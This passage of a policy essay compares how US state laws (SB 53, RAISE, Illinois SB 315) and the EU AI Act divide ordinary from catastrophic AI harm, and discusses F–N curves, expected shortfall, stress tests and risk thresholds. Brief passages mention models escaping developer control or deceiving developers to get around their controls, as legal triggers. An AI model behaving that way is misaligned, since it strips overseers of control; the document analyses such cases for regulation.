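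The agency's choice is easier if the same work reduces both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* argues that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price wants people working on the two kinds of risk to cooperate, partly to avoid wasteful specialisation and partly because decisions made now may limit later options.

Incident reporting can serve both aims, but much depends on what companies have to report. If the law covers only deaths and very large losses, companies won't report the refused loans. If it covers every wrong answer from a chatbot, the near misses may be hard to find among millions of trivial reports. Sorting reports by cause and possible damage, as suggested earlier, would help an agency look for catastrophes. If companies also had to say who was affected, the same reports would help it find discrimination.

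Audits can share costs in a similar way. Suppose an audit for bias and an audit for security each cost $3 million, of which $2 million pays for getting access to a model and learning how it works. If the two teams shared that preparation, the audits would together cost $4 million instead of $6 million. The teams would still need different skills, since the bias team would compare refusal rates between groups of borrowers and the security team would try to break in. Few governments outside Europe have general laws that require such work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared four areas, including evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents, and found that only the European Union had binding general AI law in all four.

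Other measures help with only one kind of harm. Swoboda and colleagues mostly reject the claim that concern about catastrophe is a distraction, but they accept that some trade-offs exist. Their example is removing bias and toxic content from a model's training data, which might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. Conversely, an expert who tests whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen may know nothing about lending.

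Some measures against one harm can make the other worse. When a developer keeps a powerful model secret, it is harder for attackers to copy the model, but also harder for outside researchers to check whether the model treats people fairly. The agency could give approved researchers supervised access, but vetting and supervising them would take time from the same ten specialists.

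## How current rules divide ordinary from catastrophic harm

Lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing between the two kinds of harm by writing separate rules for each, though some dangers fit neither set. In the United States and the European Union, rules on extreme harm apply to the few companies that build the most powerful models. Rules on ordinary harm apply mainly to the banks, employers and other organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, and to their suppliers.

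### More than 50 victims or $1 billion

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by both its size and its cause. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

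- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy this definition almost word for word, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Their threshold is low by the standards of research on catastrophe. The top level of harm in the Delphi study began at a million deaths, about 20,000 times the laws' threshold.

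All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this might require another law.

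None of the three states sets a level of risk that a developer may not exceed. Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls this the first such requirement in the country. But the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

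The laws contain one strict rule about marginal risk. They exclude information that people could find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The baseline for judging marginal risk is therefore a world without such models. Unlike the competitor clauses in some companies' frameworks, this rule does not let a developer excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one.

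### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of victims. A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's introductory text mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harmful bias, so the EU's idea of extreme harm overlaps with what counts as ordinary harm in the argument for focusing on rare, extreme events.

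The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue for the developer. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers who sign it must always consider the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and must also look for others. When deciding whether a risk is systemic, they consider how fast it would develop, whether it could set off further harm and how hard it would be to reverse.

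| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Size of harm | More than 50 victims or $1 billion | Same | Same | No number |
| Must it be a single incident? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
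| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest EU fine would be €600 million. California's largest fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. California's fine could still matter to a company that dislikes bad publicity, but it adds little to the weak financial incentives Shavell describes.

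### The rules for ordinary harm

The EU's AI Act classes a bank's loan-screening model as "high-risk", along with systems that select job applicants. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems also have duties. The category depends on what a system is for, so a model can be high-risk even if it needs little computing power and affects few people.

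These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect that July and postponed them until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. So in late 2026 the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for neglecting systemic risk, but it cannot yet enforce the Act's main rules on loan screening. The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, although the result looks like the displacement that critics fear. European laws on data protection and discrimination still protect borrowers.

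American borrowers rely mostly on older laws too. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to tell applicants why they were turned down. State legislators writing AI laws have focused more on jobs. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and required them to tell workers when they use it. That law covers an employer with a cheap screening program, but the state's new law on catastrophic risk covers only developers of the largest models.

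Connecticut's legislature passed a law in May 2026 with safeguards for AI in employment, consumer services and products for young people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). By contrast, Colorado that month replaced its broad 2024 law on AI in important decisions with one based mainly on telling people about the AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important testing requirements.

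### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal law could override all of these state laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws" that it considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had already created a Justice Department team to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. But a president cannot repeal a state law. At the end of November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were still orders, plans and proposals, not statutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

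Federal proposals to override state AI rules differ in whether they mainly affect those on ordinary harm or those on catastrophic harm. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. That would mainly affect rules on ordinary harm. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced the same month by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws on catastrophic risk. The bill would not affect general laws, rules for organisations that use AI or protections for minors.

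There is a good case for national rules on catastrophe, since a pathogen released in Illinois would spread to other states, and separate reporting systems in three states add paperwork without adding much safety. The two representatives' earlier draft was in some ways stricter than the state laws. It used nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but required audits every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But it would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, leaving them to rely on the federal auditors.

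On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that stronger state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not yet released the full text. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January. It is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

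### Hard cases

The attack on air traffic control would kill 4,000 people, eighty times the threshold in the state laws, but those laws might not cover it. The attackers are not using one of the listed weapons, and the model has not escaped anyone's control, so the attack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The same 4,000 deaths would probably count if the attackers gave an AI agent a target and left it to work, but probably not if they directed the model at each step.

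Accidents are also hard to fit into the definition. If hospitals across the country used one model to calculate doses, a bad update could kill 500 patients without anyone making a weapon or committing a crime. The model would have done what its developer had unintentionally built it to do. Correlated failures like this are one of the main reasons to expect a fat tail, but the state laws mostly leave them out. The laws also do not count a fall in share prices as property damage, so AI traders could cause a trillion-dollar loss in the stock market without reaching the $1 billion threshold.

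Suppose AI systems cheat 40,000 people out of $50,000 each over three years, or $2 billion in all. The state laws require the harm to come from a single incident, but they don't define "incident". If one AI agent committed all the frauds on its own as part of one campaign, a lawyer could argue that they were a single incident. If many criminals used the same model separately, the largest incident might involve only a few million dollars in losses. The EU rules don't require a single incident, so a developer who could foresee fraud on this scale might have to treat it as a systemic risk. Ordinary fraud laws apply in both places, but they target the criminals and may not cover the developer.

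Suppose police arrest terrorists who used a model to help make a nerve agent, the day before they planned to release it. The developer should already have assessed this risk, but it would probably not have to report the plot. An event generally has to cause death, injury or catastrophic harm to count as a "critical safety incident". The theft of a model counts only after somebody gets hurt, although California's separate whistleblower rules also count property damage.

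Developers must report an event that harms nobody only if a model deceives them to get around their controls, the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it under such a law only if it met all these conditions, and lawyers could dispute each one. New York may close part of this gap. Its new AI office can require further reports, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

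The EU also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, but a single death or a serious breach of fundamental rights is enough. Neither approach requires companies to report every near miss, which is the information regulators need most when catastrophes are too rare to provide useful statistics.

Suppose products from a dozen companies gradually leave people so misinformed that they ignore official warnings, and an epidemic kills 100,000 more people than it otherwise would. No state law on catastrophic risk would apply, because there was no single incident and no model did any of the three listed things. New York's law also explicitly allows a developer to argue that someone or something else was responsible. The EU's wording is broad enough to cover effects on society as a whole, but each developer has to assess only its own model and could reasonably find that its share of the harm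 was small.

Under the narrow American definition, companies know what they have to assess, and officials can't use the law to regulate any product they dislike. The EU's definition covers more of the ways a catastrophe could happen, but it leaves developers and officials to argue about what counts as "significant."

### Limits that tighten as accidents get larger

A single threshold, such as more than 50 deaths, puts 51 deaths and 5 million deaths in the same category. Safety engineers who assess chemical plants often use F–N curves instead, which plot how often accidents kill N or more people (F) against N. A regulator can then set a limit on F for every value of N.

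The UK's Health and Safety Executive suggests that the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should be below 1 in 5,000. Analysts often scale this limit in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, N, which gives 0.01/N. The Dutch guideline for chemical plants, 0.001/N², falls much faster as N grows.

| Accident kills at least | Highest yearly chance, British line | Highest yearly chance, Dutch guideline |
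|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 4,000 people | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 16 billion |

If the attack on air traffic control had a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, its probability would be 400 times the British limit and 16 million times the Dutch one. These limits are for one plant and the attack threatens a whole country, so a fair limit would be looser. But even if a country had a thousand such plants, each exactly at the Dutch limit, the attack would be 16,000 times as likely as a disaster of that size somewhere among them.

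The power of N in each limit is a tail exponent, α, so a government that chooses a limit also chooses how fat a tail it will tolerate. On the British line α is 1, and each tenfold range of death tolls adds the same number of expected deaths. On the Dutch line α is 2, and each tenfold range adds a tenth as many expected deaths as the one before.

If the probability of a disaster falls more slowly than the British limit as the number of deaths rises, it will eventually exceed that limit. Suppose the yearly chance that an AI system kills N or more people is 0.0001/N^0.7. The chance that it kills at least one person is 100 times lower than the limit allows, but the system exceeds the limit above about 4.6 million deaths. A regulator who tested only for small accidents would approve it. F–N curves are therefore useful when engineers can estimate the frequency of large accidents, as they can for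 leaking tanks, but much less useful for an attack whose likelihood depends on somebody's intentions.

### Why banks stopped relying on value at risk

Bank regulators had a similar problem with thresholds. For years they measured the risk of a bank's trading mainly by its value at risk, the loss the bank should exceed only 1% of the time. This measure doesn't reflect how large the losses could be in that 1%. Two banks can have the same value at risk even if one has a 1 in 200 chance of losing $10 million and the other has a 1 in 200 chance of losing $10 billion.

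After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, so it reflects how bad those cases are. The two measures are almost equal when losses follow a bell curve but very different when the distribution has a fat tail. Several large jurisdictions, including the EU, have postponed the change.

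| Distribution of losses | Value at risk (99%) | Expected shortfall (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around zero, standard deviation $1 million | $2.33 million | $2.34 million |
| Power law, α = 2, minimum $1 million | $10 million | $12.6 million |
| Power law, α = 1.1, minimum $1 million | $66 million | $315 million |
| Power law, α = 0.9, minimum $1 million | $167 million | infinite |

Expected shortfall is the better measure for someone worried about extreme losses, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on the rarest events. When the tail exponent is below 1, as in the fields most often compared with AI, expected shortfall is finite only if losses have a ceiling. A regulator using this measure for AI might therefore, in effect, set the result by choosing the ceiling.

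### Stress tests and risk registers

Regulators can run a stress test without estimating how likely the disaster is. The US Federal Reserve describes a severe recession, for example one with 10% unemployment and collapsing house prices, and calculates whether each large bank would still have enough capital. Regulators could test for AI failures by assuming that the most widely used model gives wrong answers for a day, then checking whether banks, hospitals and airports would notice and could work without it. This would test whether an organisation survives, unlike the exercise in which insurers price hypothetical disasters.

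A stress test can miss extreme losses if its scenario is too mild. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, passed their official stress tests until shortly before the government had to rescue them in 2008. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen blame a model that the regulator had not updated for years and a scenario that was not severe enough. A fat tail makes it hard to choose a scenario that is severe enough. If the tail exponent α is 1.1, losses that exceed the scenario's loss will average 11 times that loss, however severe the scenario is.

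The UK government's National Risk Register covers a wider range of disasters and scores each risk for likelihood and impact. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2%, and officials assess the likelihood of malicious attacks over a two-year period. The attack on air traffic control would get this score whether its yearly chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but it does more expected harm than the refused loans only at the higher chance.

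The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The government separately analyses chronic risks, which are continuous problems that gradually weaken the economy, communities or national security. This separation keeps slow dangers from always being ranked below dramatic ones. It also gives accumulative risk an official category, which the American definitions do not.

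AI does not fit neatly into the chronic or the acute category. The 2023 register listed it as a chronic risk with implications for acute ones. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, years of disinformation make it impossible to recover from an attack on the power grids. A team would have to assess both the disinformation and the attack to identify what triggers the collapse and avoid underestimating the damage.

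### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Regulators could also state directly how much risk from AI is too much. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examined this idea in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. AI companies usually set capability thresholds instead, such as the point at which a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon.

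A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself. A capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download. But a company can test a model's capabilities far more reliably than it can estimate the chance of an attack. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that companies choose risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They think governments should eventually set the acceptable level of risk.

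Suppose a regulator allows AI to raise the yearly chance of the attack on air traffic control by no more than 0.5 in 1,000. Security experts might judge that a model able to break into a realistic copy of the software without help would use up this whole allowance. Full success on that test would then become the capability threshold, so nobody would have to estimate a new probability for each model. The experts' judgment could still be badly wrong, but others could see and challenge it. The regulator would also have to decide whether the allowance applied to each model or to all models combined.

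Lawmakers have since adopted the part of this advice that is easiest to test. The three state laws require large developers to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's code calls for risk tiers based on capabilities, to which developers may add estimates of the risk itself. But all of these rules let companies choose the thresholds, and none sets an acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore comply equally well while accepting very different chances of disaster.

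### Measures that work without a forecast

F–N curves, expected shortfall and risk thresholds all require an estimate of probability. Regulators following Kolt's principles would prepare for disasters they cannot predict, and other fields have several ways of doing that.

Under international rules, a bank's exposure to any one borrower generally may not exceed 25% of its core capital. The bank should survive even if that borrower fails, so nobody has to estimate the chance of failure. The limit suggested earlier on how many airports can depend on one AI system would work the same way, though some airports would have to use a system they liked less.

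Engineers design power grids to keep working after the loss of any one major component, whatever the cause. If three systems each handled a third of a country's air traffic, each would need 50% spare capacity to cover for one that failed. With five equal systems, each would need only 25%. The grid rule assumes that components fail one at a time, so it is weakest against an attacker who hits several at once.

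Large banks must explain in advance how the authorities could wind them up without a public rescue. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. California's SB 53 has no such requirement. A shutdown plan also needs to provide for the model's users, because switching off a model that thousands of hospitals depend on could itself be a disaster.

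Aviation regulators used emergency powers to ground the Boeing 737 MAX around the world in March 2019, after two crashes and long before investigators had finished their work. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model that breaks the rules or poses a serious systemic risk, but this power is of little use against an open model that people have already downloaded. The American state laws rely mainly on fines.

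These measures require some judgment about what is worth protecting and how much to spend, but nobody has to guess α. An agency can check most of them by inspection, for example by counting how many airports use a system or ordering a practice shutdown. They therefore suit fat tails better than a rule based on a precise probability, which is likely to be wrong where the losses are largest.

### Ranking by urgency and consequence

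A more recent proposal ranks dangers without using probabilities. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) in November. The paper accepts that money and attention are limited and that governments must make trade-offs. It judges each situation by its urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often the harm already occurs, how fast it could spread and how little time there is to intervene. Consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether it is reversible.

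| | Limited, correctable consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and stop the harm from spreading | Test before release, and keep the means to take over or shut down |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

Loan refusals happen every day, and a bank can correct them, so they require a quick response. An attack on air traffic control would leave little time to intervene and could not be undone, so it requires testing AI systems before release. A gradual loss of jobs or of independent judgment requires long-term monitoring, a category that the American laws on catastrophic risk lack. The World Internet Conference also expects dangers to move between categories as evidence and safeguards change.

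The scheme matches each danger with a suitable kind of response, which makes it more useful than a single ranking by severity. But it has no numerical thresholds and relies on qualitative judgments, so two governments could put the same danger in different categories. It also offers no method for dividing an agency's ten specialists among the categories.

Because the scheme leaves out probability, an agency can use it without claiming to know the chance of an attack. But this is also its main weakness. An attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 would go in the same box as one with a chance of 1 in 100 million if both would be equally sudden and destructive. To decide which deserves a specialist, the agency would need at least a rough idea of which is more likely.
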